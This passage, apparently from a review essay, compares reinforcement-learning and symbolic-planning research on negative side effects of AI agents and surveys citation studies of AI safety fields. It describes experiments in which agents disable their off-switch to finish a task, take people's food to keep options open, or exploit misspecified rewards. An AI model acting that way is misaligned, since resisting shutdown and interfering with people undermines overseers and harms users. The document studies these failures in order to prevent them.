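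| Misspecified reward | Krakovna and colleagues; Turner and colleagues | a reward that differs from what the designer really wants |
| Low impact | Armstrong and Levinstein | changing the world little, compared with never having been switched on |
| Conservative agency | Turner and colleagues | pursuing the given reward while staying able to pursue others |
| Interference | Krakovna and colleagues | departing from the default course of action for some purpose other than the task |

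"Interference" is the likeliest to confuse a reader who moves between the strands. Krakovna and colleagues gave it an exact definition in 2020. They imagined removing the reward for the task, so that the agent earns only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. If *W* is the total discounted extra reward, π′ is the default policy and *s*₀ is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to interfere whenever some policy π satisfies

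$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Their smallest example has two states, which could stand for a dish of food on a table and the empty dish after somebody has eaten. By default the person eats the food, but the agent can prevent this. Suppose two future tasks are equally likely, one needing the food and the other the empty dish, and the discount factor is 0.99. Leaving out terms common to both policies, letting the person eat is worth 0.5 to the agent. Preventing the meal is worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.995, because the agent can still do either task later. An agent with this extra reward would therefore take the food away.

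Klassen and colleagues say an agent interferes when its plan stops others from carrying out theirs. In their overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect "non-interfering" if the agent can still finish its own task. If an agent takes a customer's sushi off the conveyor belt and then reaches its goal, it has interfered by Krakovna's definition and in Klassen's sense, but the lost meal is a non-interfering side effect in the overview's terms.

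The overview lists relative reachability under the label of non-interfering side effects. The version with a starting-state baseline failed Krakovna's sushi test for interference, but a reader used to her vocabulary could take the label as a finding that the method avoids interference.

### Carpets, sushi and off-switches

The planners' examples mostly come from homes and streets. Besides the escaped cat and the dirty carpet, Zhang and colleagues describe boxes that might contain fragile objects, and only the user knows what is in them. Saisubramanian and colleagues also drew on news reports. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. The problem emerged only after people in Asia began using the machines. They also describe self-driving cars that swerved left and right to find their position in the lane, which can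 frighten the driver on a hilly or winding road. Oregon State University collects such incidents in *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository meant to help researchers move beyond simple grids.

Klassen and colleagues invented the Canadian wildlife domain, in which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck's direct route makes all three goals impossible. Because the truck can clean up to three squares, a better plan keeps two of the goals possible.

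This example also shows why counting changes is a poor way to measure harm. Choosing the plan that changed the fewest facts about the world reduced the number of unwanted changes from 17 to 13, but all three animal goals remained impossible.

Krakovna's examples are just as domestic. In one, an agent has to remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. In another, Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking an egg with setting the kitchen on fire. The two are equally bad for an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state. The 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues is about a factory robot that might spill paint, break expensive equipment or injure workers.

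The harms in Turner and colleagues' SafeLife paper grow in scale, from a robot that breaks equipment to recommendation systems that radicalize their users and then to future AI systems that "negatively transform the world". But planning researchers also considered larger harms. Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed studying recommendation systems whose decisions slowly affect the climate, people's health or their cognitive ability, and Klassen's group repeated Russell's example of the lethal coffee-fetching robot. Both strands also used vases and boxes, so a paper's examples alone would not reliably show which strand it belonged to.

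The two fields differ more clearly on the off-switch. Turner's group tested whether an agent would disable its off-switch to finish a task, and Krakovna and colleagues repeated the test. The planners' overview sorts side effects by seven properties, none of which concerns whether the agent resists correction. Planning researchers began with examples like a vacuum cleaner that smears dirt around the house. Such a machine does not try to stop its owner from switching it off, so they had little reason to include resistance to correction.

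### An incomplete model or a wrong reward

Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute side effects to gaps in the agent's knowledge. They say these gaps arise because harms are hard to foresee, the agent may work in a setting its designers did not test, and people differ in what they mind. They therefore distinguish side effects from the value alignment problem, in which an agent's objective conflicts with human values. Their main example is the seagulls that blocked self-driving cars in Boston, because the cars' objective of not hitting things was a good one. They add that some side effects are unavoidable. If a user understands this and accepts the machine anyway, Saisubramanian and colleagues would not say that its values were misaligned.

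Krakovna and colleagues call side effects a reward-design problem, because the designer has to specify what the agent should leave alone as well as what it should do. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct any mistakes they see before the next round. A robot that breaks a machine in the first round cannot use it in the second, however good the new reward is. Turner's group therefore wanted the agent to preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward even while that reward was still unwritten.

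Each side's assumption can make the other side's solution seem of little use. If the agent lacks knowledge, an impact penalty seems unlikely to help, because the agent calculates it from the same incomplete description of the world. Asking about one carpet seems to fix only one of many flaws if the reward itself is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues expected more capable AI systems to be better at finding and exploiting such flaws. They wanted a general penalty that the designer could add without listing features.

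The two diagnoses, an incomplete model and an incomplete reward function, overlap. Saisubramanian and colleagues formally define the agent's model as a Markov decision process, which includes a reward function, so a reward that omits the carpet is one way for the model to be incomplete. Their remedy, learning a penalty from feedback, gives the agent a second reward function. Both groups also traced the difficulty to old and closely related problems in AI. Krakovna and Turner cited the frame problem, and Saisubramanian's group cited the ramification problem, which is how to specify all the indirect effects of an action.

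The Massachusetts group attributed side effects to an incomplete model rather than a wrong reward, but not all planning research did. In the 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the robot has a complete model of the house and lacks only information about what its user minds. Klassen and colleagues chose to study only underspecified objectives, though they noted that inaccurate models can also cause side effects. They therefore started from much the same problem as Krakovna and Turner, which may help explain why they considered Krakovna and Turner's methods closest to their own.

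It is more useful for sorting individual cases:

| Case | What the agent does not know about the world | What its reward leaves out | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet in the Michigan room | nothing | the carpet | a question to the user, or an impact penalty |
| Box pushed over a rug | that this dirties the rug | the rug | feedback, or moving the rug |
| Seagulls in the road | that they will move if the car edges forward | nothing | adding this fact to the car's software |
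| Off-switch | nothing | leaving the switch alone | a penalty on gains in ability as well as losses |

Engineers solved the seagull problem by giving the cars the knowledge they lacked. Impact penalties would not have solved it, because a waiting car is already doing nothing, and a penalty measured against inaction gives it no reason to move.

The off-switch is the opposite case, because better knowledge of the world does not remove the agent's reason to disable it. In the 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues, three of the agents that failed the off-switch test had perfect models of their environment and some form of side-effect penalty, but not the right one.

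Cases like the carpet are the most common in both strands' papers, and for these a designer could use either strand's methods. The choice depends mainly on whether the designer can describe the environment with a manageable set of features. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that specifying disruptions by hand can be sufficient in a narrow set of environments, and a household robot may well work in one of these. They objected that such methods need a lot of human input and would probably not scale to more complex and varied environments.

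The groups' different aims also affected how they read each other's work. Saisubramanian and colleagues classified the future-tasks method as one for side effects that are not safety-critical, although Krakovna and colleagues had presented it as progress towards a general principle for specifying the objectives of more advanced AI. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the experiments in the future-tasks paper involved boxes, vases and sushi on small grids, and the larger purpose appears mainly in its statement on broader impact.

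### Whether people would help

Krakovna and Turner wanted to reduce the work left to people but still relied on them. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning from human feedback how much each state matters, and in 2020 they suggested learning the likely future tasks in the same way. Turner's repeated game depends on designers noticing and correcting mistakes. The Michigan robot consults a person before it acts, and the Massachusetts robot learns from people after deployment. Turner's method is meant to ensure that a later correction will still be useful.

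The planning researchers collected some evidence on whether users would cooperate. In 2021 Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein published a survey of attitudes to side effects at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Saisubramanian described this survey, which covered robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, in her talk. Respondents were generally willing to accept a less efficient route to avoid mild side effects. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, they were also generally willing to make minor changes to their surroundings to reduce the effects.

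These answers support two of the Massachusetts group's assumptions, that users will allow a robot some slack and that some may be willing to move a rug. But Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a user might prefer some dirt on the rug if keeping it clean made the robot take ten times as long.

The survey has little bearing on Krakovna's and Turner's doubts. A survey about hypothetical machines can measure whether people are willing to help, but not whether they could foresee a harm or recognise it in time. A vacuum cleaner's owner can see a dirty carpet and complain, but could not easily supervise a system that acts in many unfamiliar settings, which is the situation Krakovna's group had in mind.

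### Why symbolic planners started late

Researchers in symbolic planning took up side effects later than those who worked with MDPs. Klassen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, apart from their own papers, nearly all the research on side effects had used MDPs or similar models, often with reinforcement learning. They suggested this may be because people usually write symbolic planning problems by hand, often without the symbols a planner would need to represent side effects.

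A hand-written delivery problem might record only the positions of the robot and the parcel. If the robot breaks a vase on the way, the break doesn't change the recorded state. Klassen and colleagues count only changes to that state as side effects, so the broken vase is not one.

Classical planning also normally assumes that nobody else acts and that nothing happens by itself, so a robot has no other people's activities to disrupt, and a starting-state baseline cannot make it interfere with them. Two difficulties that occupied Krakovna and Turner, other people's actions and natural changes, therefore hardly arise in an ordinary classical planning problem.

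The explanation is plausible, but side effects can be studied in problems written by hand. Krakovna's vases and the Michigan group's carpets were in small, hand-made worlds, where the researchers had put them on purpose. Symbolic planning researchers could have done the same, but their usual problems gave them little reason to.

Adding more detail also made it slower to plan around side effects. Klassen and colleagues tested three versions of a storage problem that differed only in the number of irrelevant objects. An ordinary planner took 0.4 seconds on each. To find the plan that changed the fewest facts, their program needed about 8 seconds for the original version, 54 with two copies of each object and 213 with three. Most of that time went on planning, and less than a quarter on first converting the problem into a form the planner could use, a step they thought they could improve.

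## What large citation studies of AI safety can add

In 2020 Krakovna's and Turner's groups each cited one planning paper on side effects when at least four were available. Whether that is unusual depends on how often researchers in neighbouring parts of AI cite each other, and nine papers are too few to show this. Bibliometric studies use statistics to analyse thousands of papers. None of the studies below separates the planning strand from the existential-risk strand, but two measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. Others count citations between whole subfields of AI, which gives a rough idea of how much cross-citation is normal.

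### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports that 83.1% of co-authorship ties join two people from the same field, either AI safety or AI ethics. This percentage measures homophily, the tendency of researchers to work with or cite others in their own group.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those whose main subject was neither field. This left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety matches by its total number of matches. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword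 scored 0.75.

They scored authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers, and included only authors with at least two papers. Of these 4,564 authors, they classed 1,233 as pure safety, 1,003 as pure ethics and 2,328 as mixed.

With more than half the authors mixed, 83.1% is surprisingly high. Roytburg and Miller also gave separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The three percentages fit together if the calculation leaves out every tie to a mixed author. Suppose there are 100 ties between safety researchers. The 73.5% then implies about 36 ties between safety and ethics researchers, and the 68.2% implies about 77 between ethics researchers:

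$$\frac{100 + 77}{100 + 77 + 36} \approx 0.831$$

If that is how they calculated it, the headline figure describes only people whose papers all fall on one side. A single keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed, so the figure would exclude the people most likely to connect the two fields.

Homophily also depends on the sizes of the groups. If a share *p* of researchers belongs to one group and everyone chooses co-authors at random, the expected homophily is *p*² + (1 − *p*)²:

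| Sizes of the two groups | Homophily expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 50% |
| 1,233 and 1,003, as in the safety–ethics study | 50.5% |
| 900 and 100 | 82% |

Homophily of 83.1% is far above chance for two groups of similar size. With 900 researchers in one group and 100 in the other, it would be about what chance produces, even though people in the smaller group would have 90% of their ties outside it. Roytburg and Miller tested for this by shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the researchers while keeping the network fixed. The real homophily was well above the shuffled values, so the division between the two fields is not an effect of group size.

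Some of their other results are weaker. They describe the link between the fields as fragile because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so paths between arbitrary groups would depend on these authors almost as much. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance, but the share was even lower for pairs within ethics, at 15.0%.

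The sample includes AAAI, with 779 papers after filtering, but not IJCAI, AAMAS or ICAPS. It therefore misses three side-effect papers: the first Michigan paper, the multi-objective paper from Massachusetts and the Toronto group's AAMAS paper. Five others appeared at conferences and in years that the sample covers: the second Michigan paper, Klassen and colleagues' symbolic-planning paper, both AUP papers and the future-tasks paper. The filter may have removed them, though. The printed safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "corrigibility" but not "side effects", although Roytburg and Miller put negative side effects first in their list of the problems that defined the field.

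Even a perfect sample would not help much in measuring how separate the two strands were, because papers from both would normally count as safety research. If Turner and Saisubramanian wrote a paper together, it would count as a collaboration within one field.

Co-authorship is also a poor guide to citation here. None of the nine side-effect papers has authors from both strands, unless Tadepalli counts as a planner, in which case both AUP papers do. The strands therefore look almost completely separate by co-authorship, yet the later planning papers cited about half or more of the existential-risk papers available to them. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, and they acknowledge that it cannot rule out an exchange of ideas.

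### How papers mention the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what safety and ethics papers say about each other. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of the AAAI/ACM ethics conference and of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. Safety has no comparable conference, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

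A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions, and integration measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns or methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gave four categories:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 95.4% |
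| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 2.0% (72 papers) |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.7% (59 papers) |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 0.9% (32 papers) |

Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to confront the other field (1.48% versus 0.34%), but less likely to bridge the two (1.19% versus 2.14%).

The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged include some that refer to the other field. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to it, while another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers refer to it too briefly to leave the disengaged category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score cannot show that anyone refused, since a paper on measuring bias in loan decisions may have no reason to discuss human extinction.

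The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only modestly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

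The same scheme can be tried on the side-effect papers, with the two strands in place of safety and ethics. The SafeLife paper, which cites the Michigan work in a bracket, would count as disengaged. The Toronto group's AAMAS paper, which generalizes Krakovna's method and tests a version of it, would count as bridging. The future-tasks paper is harder to place. If its short objection to the Michigan method counts as high engagement, its low integration makes it a case of radical confrontation, the category for papers that try to discredit a whole field. The scheme was built for arguments about which risks matter most and does not fit an ordinary technical objection.

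Sorting papers by conference can also misclassify them. The first AUP paper falls in the ethics half of this sample because it appeared at the AAAI/ACM ethics conference, even though Turner was concerned with long-term risk.

### Leaving out the forums

An earlier review by the same two researchers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), shows how much the choice of sources matters. They wanted to show that safety research covers much more than existential risk. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, up to 1 November 2023, and added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, including the one by Amodei and colleagues. Screening left 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest type concerned noisy or unusual data, and none of the eight was called side effects.

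The search terms favour reinforcement-learning papers over planning papers. A paper had to mention AI or some kind of machine learning in its title, abstract or keywords, and the list of terms includes "reinforcement learning" but not "planning". A reinforcement-learning paper on side effects could therefore meet this requirement by naming its method, while a planning paper also had to mention AI or machine learning.

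Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and said so among the review's limitations. This was reasonable for a review of peer-reviewed research, but in a study of separation it could hide a gap or create one. Suppose existential-risk researchers have written 10 conference papers and 40 forum posts on side effects:

| Invented case | Conference papers citing a planner | Forum posts citing a planner | Share without forums | Share with forums |
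|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum writers ignore planners | 4 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 40% | 12% |
| Forum writers discuss planners | 1 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 10% | 42% |

A study without forums would miss most of the separation in the first case and report a separation that hardly exists in the second. Nobody has counted the real posts. Schimpf and Fluri's mention of environment shaping and the Toronto papers' credit to Turner's informal discussion suggest that the forums connected the strands a little. A study limited to peer-reviewed work would miss these links.

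An older study, *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), has a similar gap, and its count ends before most of the side-effect papers appeared. Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched for safety papers published from 1985 to 2019, with separate queries for topics such as reward hacking, safe exploration and value alignment, but none for side effects. They also warned that ideas are harder to share when they are published in blogs and blog comments, but they counted papers by topic and did not measure who cited whom.

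### How often AI subfields cite each other

The closest available base rate comes from Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and divided them into five subfields. AAAI and IJCAI make up a general AI group of 24,248 papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS make up a machine-learning group of 23,135. For each pair of subfields, they compared the number of citations with the number expected if subject made no difference:

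$$R_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{E_{ij}}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{N_i}{N} \times \frac{N_j}{N} \times C$$

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is the number of citations from subfield *i* to subfield *j*, *N*ᵢ and *N*ⱼ are the numbers of papers in each, and *N* and *C* are the total numbers of papers and citations. A ratio of 1 means that *i* cites *j* as often as expected given their sizes. Machine learning has about 21.7% of the papers and general AI about 22.7%, so citations from machine learning to general AI would be expected to make up 0.217 × 0.227, or about 4.9%, of the total.

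Machine-learning papers cited every other subfield at no more than 0.3 times the expected rate. The ratio of actual to expected citations between general AI and the other subfields was mostly 0.2 to 0.6. It is therefore normal in the field for someone who publishes at NeurIPS to rarely cite AAAI or IJCAI papers.

This does not show that machine-learning researchers neglect AAAI and IJCAI in particular. In the most recent period, papers at those two conferences cited their own subfield at only about 0.4 times the expected rate. The expected rate is calculated as if every paper gave and received citations equally often, so a subfield whose papers are rarely cited will seem neglected by every subfield, including itself. Li and colleagues' sample is also incomplete. Roytburg and Miller counted almost 34,000 papers at the same three machine-learning conferences from 2020 onwards, more than Li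 and colleagues have for 25 years. The sample also leaves out AAMAS and ICAPS, and AAAI and IJCAI publish research on many subjects besides planning.

A second study, *How Does Research Evolve?* by Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion. It covered 32,559 papers on language, vision and machine learning, with NeurIPS as the only machine-learning conference. The researchers inferred many links between papers from similar wording, but they also checked 138,049 real citations. From 2022 to 2024, NeurIPS papers cited other NeurIPS papers 2.26 times as often as expected, vision papers 0.65 times and language papers 0.38 times. Vision papers cited NeurIPS papers 1.12 times as often as expected, a higher rate than in the other direction. Li and colleagues found the same imbalance between vision and machine learning.

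In side-effect research, planners similarly cited the NeurIPS papers more than Krakovna and Turner cited planners. This imbalance may partly reflect a general habit in machine learning. Neighbouring fields don't always cite each other so unevenly. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), a study of computer simulations in ecology, epidemiology and cancer research, found that the subfields cited each other fairly evenly.

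These rates can be applied to the future-tasks paper, which in autumn 2020 could cite five other existential-risk papers on side effects and at least four planning papers. If it had room for five of these nine, chosen at random, it would cite 5 × 4/9, or about 2.2, planning papers on average. At 0.3 times that rate it would cite about 0.7, and at 0.65 times about 1.4. It cited one, which is roughly what we would expect from the field's citation habits. Even a random choice would include no more than one planning paper about one time in six. The SafeLife paper also cited only one, but this adds little evidence because Krakovna commented on Turner's drafts, so the two groups' choices were not independent.

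This comparison is probably too lenient, because most NeurIPS papers have no reason to cite a planning paper, and that lowers the field's average. Two papers that try to stop a robot from breaking a vase have a much better reason to cite each other. Planning researchers cited the existential-risk work at well above the usual rate between subfields, so their behaviour may need more explanation than Krakovna's or Turner's.

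The biology study's method would suit side-effect research if there were more papers. The study shuffled the subfield labels among papers from the same year 1,000 times and compared the real citations with the shuffled ones. Shuffling within years accounts for the order of publication. Among the nine side-effect papers, however, only 2018 and 2020 have papers from both strands. The labels can be arranged in two ways for 2018 and three for 2020, which makes six arrangements, including the real one, so even the most extreme result possible would occur by chance one time in six. A proper test would need dozens more papers, including preprints and forum posts, and someone to assign them to strands without first seeing their reference lists.

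## Ideas reinvented, borrowed and left unused

A missing citation does harm only if the uncited paper contained something the other group could have used. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described this kind of loss in 1986 and called it undiscovered public knowledge. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which too little blood reaches the fingers, often have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had connected the two findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment until Swanson did.

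Side-effect researchers suffered a similar loss if one group had published an idea that the other needed and nobody passed it on. A missing citation did little harm if someone noticed the overlap at once, or if the idea would not have worked in the other group's setting.

### Whitelisting

Turner's first method resembled the one from Michigan. In *Worrying about the Vase*, his forum post of June 2018, the agent divides its surroundings into objects and receives a penalty for any change that is not on its whitelist. The whitelist can permit a change without permitting its reverse. For example, it can allow a broken vase to become whole without allowing a whole vase to break, so an agent receives no penalty for repairing vases.

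The robot in Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper also has a list of things it may change, and it asks its user about adding to the list. A commenter on Turner's post pointed this out and asked what advantages Turner's version had. Turner replied with many, some more convincing than others.

Turner's best point was that somebody has to define every feature for the Michigan robot. He asked how it would classify a door that is closed but unlocked, or slightly ajar. His own agent needs only to recognise objects and keep track of them. He also pointed out that the Michigan robot cannot accept a small unlisted change in return for a large benefit, and that it has no plan if every route includes an unlisted change. Both criticisms were correct in 2018, but Zhang and colleagues dealt with the second in 2020, in the paper that neither Turner's nor Krakovna's group cited.

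Turner said that his method works in environments with random outcomes, but he was less convincing when he said that he could not see how to extend the Michigan method to them. The Michigan linear program already includes the probability of each outcome. The method's real difficulty is that it rules out any policy with even a tiny chance of an unlisted change. If every route across a room carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of bumping a table, the Michigan robot would have no safe route, whereas Turner's agent would subtract a thousandth of the penalty and cross the room.

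He also argued that if somebody must list every feature anyway, marking each one as allowed or forbidden adds little work. But a company's engineers would write the list once, while every customer would have to mark it. If the company described homes with 200 features and sold its robot to 1,000 households, customers would have to make 200,000 decisions in total. The Michigan robot would instead ask each customer a question or two.

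This duplication does not meet Swanson's test. Singh had presented the Michigan method only six months earlier, the commenter connected the two ideas almost immediately, and Turner replaced whitelisting with AUP by February 2019. That month he described the Michigan method as a "whitelisted constraint scheme", probably because the commenter had called both methods whitelists.

The exchange may have been more useful on what Krakovna's group later called interference. The commenter warned that a whitelisting agent would try to prevent changes it had not caused, and suggested comparing the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Turner doubted that this would be enough. People respond to what an agent does, so the agent would still be penalized for their responses and would have a reason to restrict them.

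### A planning paper from 1994

Planning researchers had worked on side effects long before either group. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni described a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They wanted planners that could follow two kinds of standing instruction, dont-disturb and restore.

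A dont-disturb instruction applies throughout the plan, and a restore instruction applies only at the end. Let *W*₀ be a description of the world at the start, *W*ⱼ after action *j* and *W*ₙ after the last action. *C* is the condition to protect, θ fills in particular objects, such as one file, and *G* is the goal. The symbol ⊨ means "implies". The two instructions are then:

$$\text{dont-disturb}(C):\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta \text{ for every } j$$

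$$\text{restore}(C):\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta$$

The last part of the restore rule lets the user's goal override the rule. If a user's command requires a file to stay uncompressed, the program leaves it uncompressed. However, the program must refuse a command that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb instruction.

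Suppose a program is instructed that every file must either stay on the disk or have a copy on tape. If deleting a paper that has no copy would break this instruction, the planner detects the violation and can either copy the paper to tape first or look for something else to delete. Weld and Etzioni showed that checking for violations takes little time for each action the planner adds.

For restore instructions, the planner first finds a way to reach the goal and then tries to undo its side effects. In the three-route room, a robot asked to restore both the carpet and the box can therefore plan the quickest route, across the carpet, find no way to remove the stain, and leave it there. The user would do better to protect the carpet with dont-disturb and the box with restore, because the robot would then go past the box and push it back afterwards. Weld and Etzioni knew of this weakness but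 feared that reconsidering the first plan could mean searching through every possible plan.

Their method also doesn't solve the central difficulty of the vase example, because someone has to think of the carpet beforehand. The Michigan robot instead leaves alone, by default, anything nobody has mentioned. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user might permit a change if the robot undoes it, which is close to a restore instruction.

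The Toronto group came closer still. One method by Klassen and colleagues looks for the plan that changes the fewest facts by the end, not counting changes the goal requires. This is the same as giving a restore instruction for every fact and breaking as few of those instructions as possible. Yet they wrote that classical planning seemed to have overlooked underspecified objectives, and they did not cite the 1994 paper, which had appeared in the same conference series as theirs. The future-tasks paper by Krakovna and colleagues and the reinforcement-learning paper by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't cite it either.

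This is some evidence that researchers forgot the 1994 method, but not that a barrier separated the two strands, because planning researchers forgot it too. Forgetting it most likely led to slower programs. Klassen's program plans the route and the cleanup together, so it would avoid the carpet where the 1994 method would not, but it took at least 15 times as long as an ordinary planner in every test. Weld and Etzioni argued that where most actions are easy to reverse, as in kitchens and computer files, cleaning up adds work only in proportion to the number of things to put back. The Toronto papers include no test of whether Weld and Etzioni's shortcut would have saved time.

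### Future tasks

Krakovna's future-tasks method had much more influence on planners. Its basic form, a reward for staying able to do later tasks, gave the agent a reason to take away somebody's dinner. Krakovna and colleagues removed that reason by imagining a second agent that follows the default policy. For each future task *i*, the real agent's reward depends on

$$V_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

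Here *s* is the agent's state, *s′* is the state the default policy would have reached by then, and *N*ᵢ is the number of steps needed to complete task *i* from a given state. The larger of the two step counts determines the reward, so the agent gains nothing by being closer to completing a task than it would have been under the default policy.

In the earlier example with two future tasks, preventing the meal was worth 0.995 to the agent and allowing it was worth 0.5. With the comparison, the imaginary agent can never do the task that needs the food, so preventing the meal is worth only 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Allowing it is still worth 0.5, so the agent leaves the food alone. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the comparison works in any environment without random events, and left the general case with random events to later research.

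They tested the method on the sushi restaurant and four small grids. In the two coin puzzles, the agent collects coins and can get to them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it cannot recover them. The table gives the average number of bad outcomes in each run:

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase in the way | Box and corner | Coins, two boxes | Coins, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
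| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Neural-network version, no comparison | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural-network version, with comparison | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent rewarded for being able to return to the start does badly in the coin puzzles because coins disappear when it collects them. After collecting one, it can never return to the start, so it loses no further reward by trapping boxes.

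These experiments were also fairer than the ones on relative reachability, where the researchers chose the weight using a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Here the researchers used the largest weight that still let the agent do its task, which a real designer could find.

But the new method may have brought back the problem of offsetting. It compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the start, and relative reachability had failed the test for offsetting when it used this baseline with discounted rewards. Krakovna and colleagues say that the two methods create the same incentives when nothing is random, so a future-tasks agent might also put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. They did not test for this in any of their five environments.

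### Other people's tasks

The Toronto group kept the idea of future tasks but asked who would be doing them. In the symbolic version, Klassen and colleagues score a plan by the goals it puts out of other agents' reach:

$$\sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer achieve } G\big]$$

*H* lists goals, each paired with an agent that might pursue it and could have achieved it at the start, and *w* gives each pair a weight. If the weights are the probabilities that each pair comes next, the score is the probability that the robot has blocked the next agent from achieving its goal. Subtracting the score from 1 gives Krakovna's basic reward without discounting, except that each task belongs to the agent that would carry it out.

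An ordinary planner can find the plan with the lowest score if the researchers add some bookkeeping to the problem. In the Canadian wildlife example, the planner gets the truck to the factory and then saves a copy of the world. It lets the beaver try to reach the tree, restores the copy, and lets the raccoon try to reach the fountain. The planner may also give up on a goal, which adds the goal's weight to the score, so the plan with the lowest score is the one that blocks the least.

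Klassen and colleagues also used a stricter measure, based on whether each animal could still reach its goal by the path it had already planned. One of their plans blocks only one of the three animals' goals, but it forces the raccoon to take a detour to the fountain. By the stricter measure, this plan disrupts two of the three animals' paths, while the best plan disrupts one. The best plan also blocks only one goal, since an animal whose path is still clear can reach its goal.

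In five of 12 test problems, ordinary planning made at least one other agent's goal impossible. Three of those five were versions of the same storage problem. Plans chosen to protect goals blocked only the goal in the wildlife example. In a floor-tile problem, the plan that changed the fewest facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left possible. Plans that protected goals took longer to find, and for the truck, planning time rose from half a second to 38 seconds.

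In the reinforcement-learning version, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measured how many extra steps each agent needed in their simulated kitchen. In each cell below, the first number is for the robot and the second for the next agent. A negative number means that the robot saved the next agent some steps:

| Robot's extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
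| For its own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| For the next agent's abilities | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

The peanut task shows the difference best. A robot that imagines itself as the next cook spends one step cleaning, which would be enough for the robot but not for someone with an allergy. A robot that considers the real next cook spends two steps disinfecting the kitchen.

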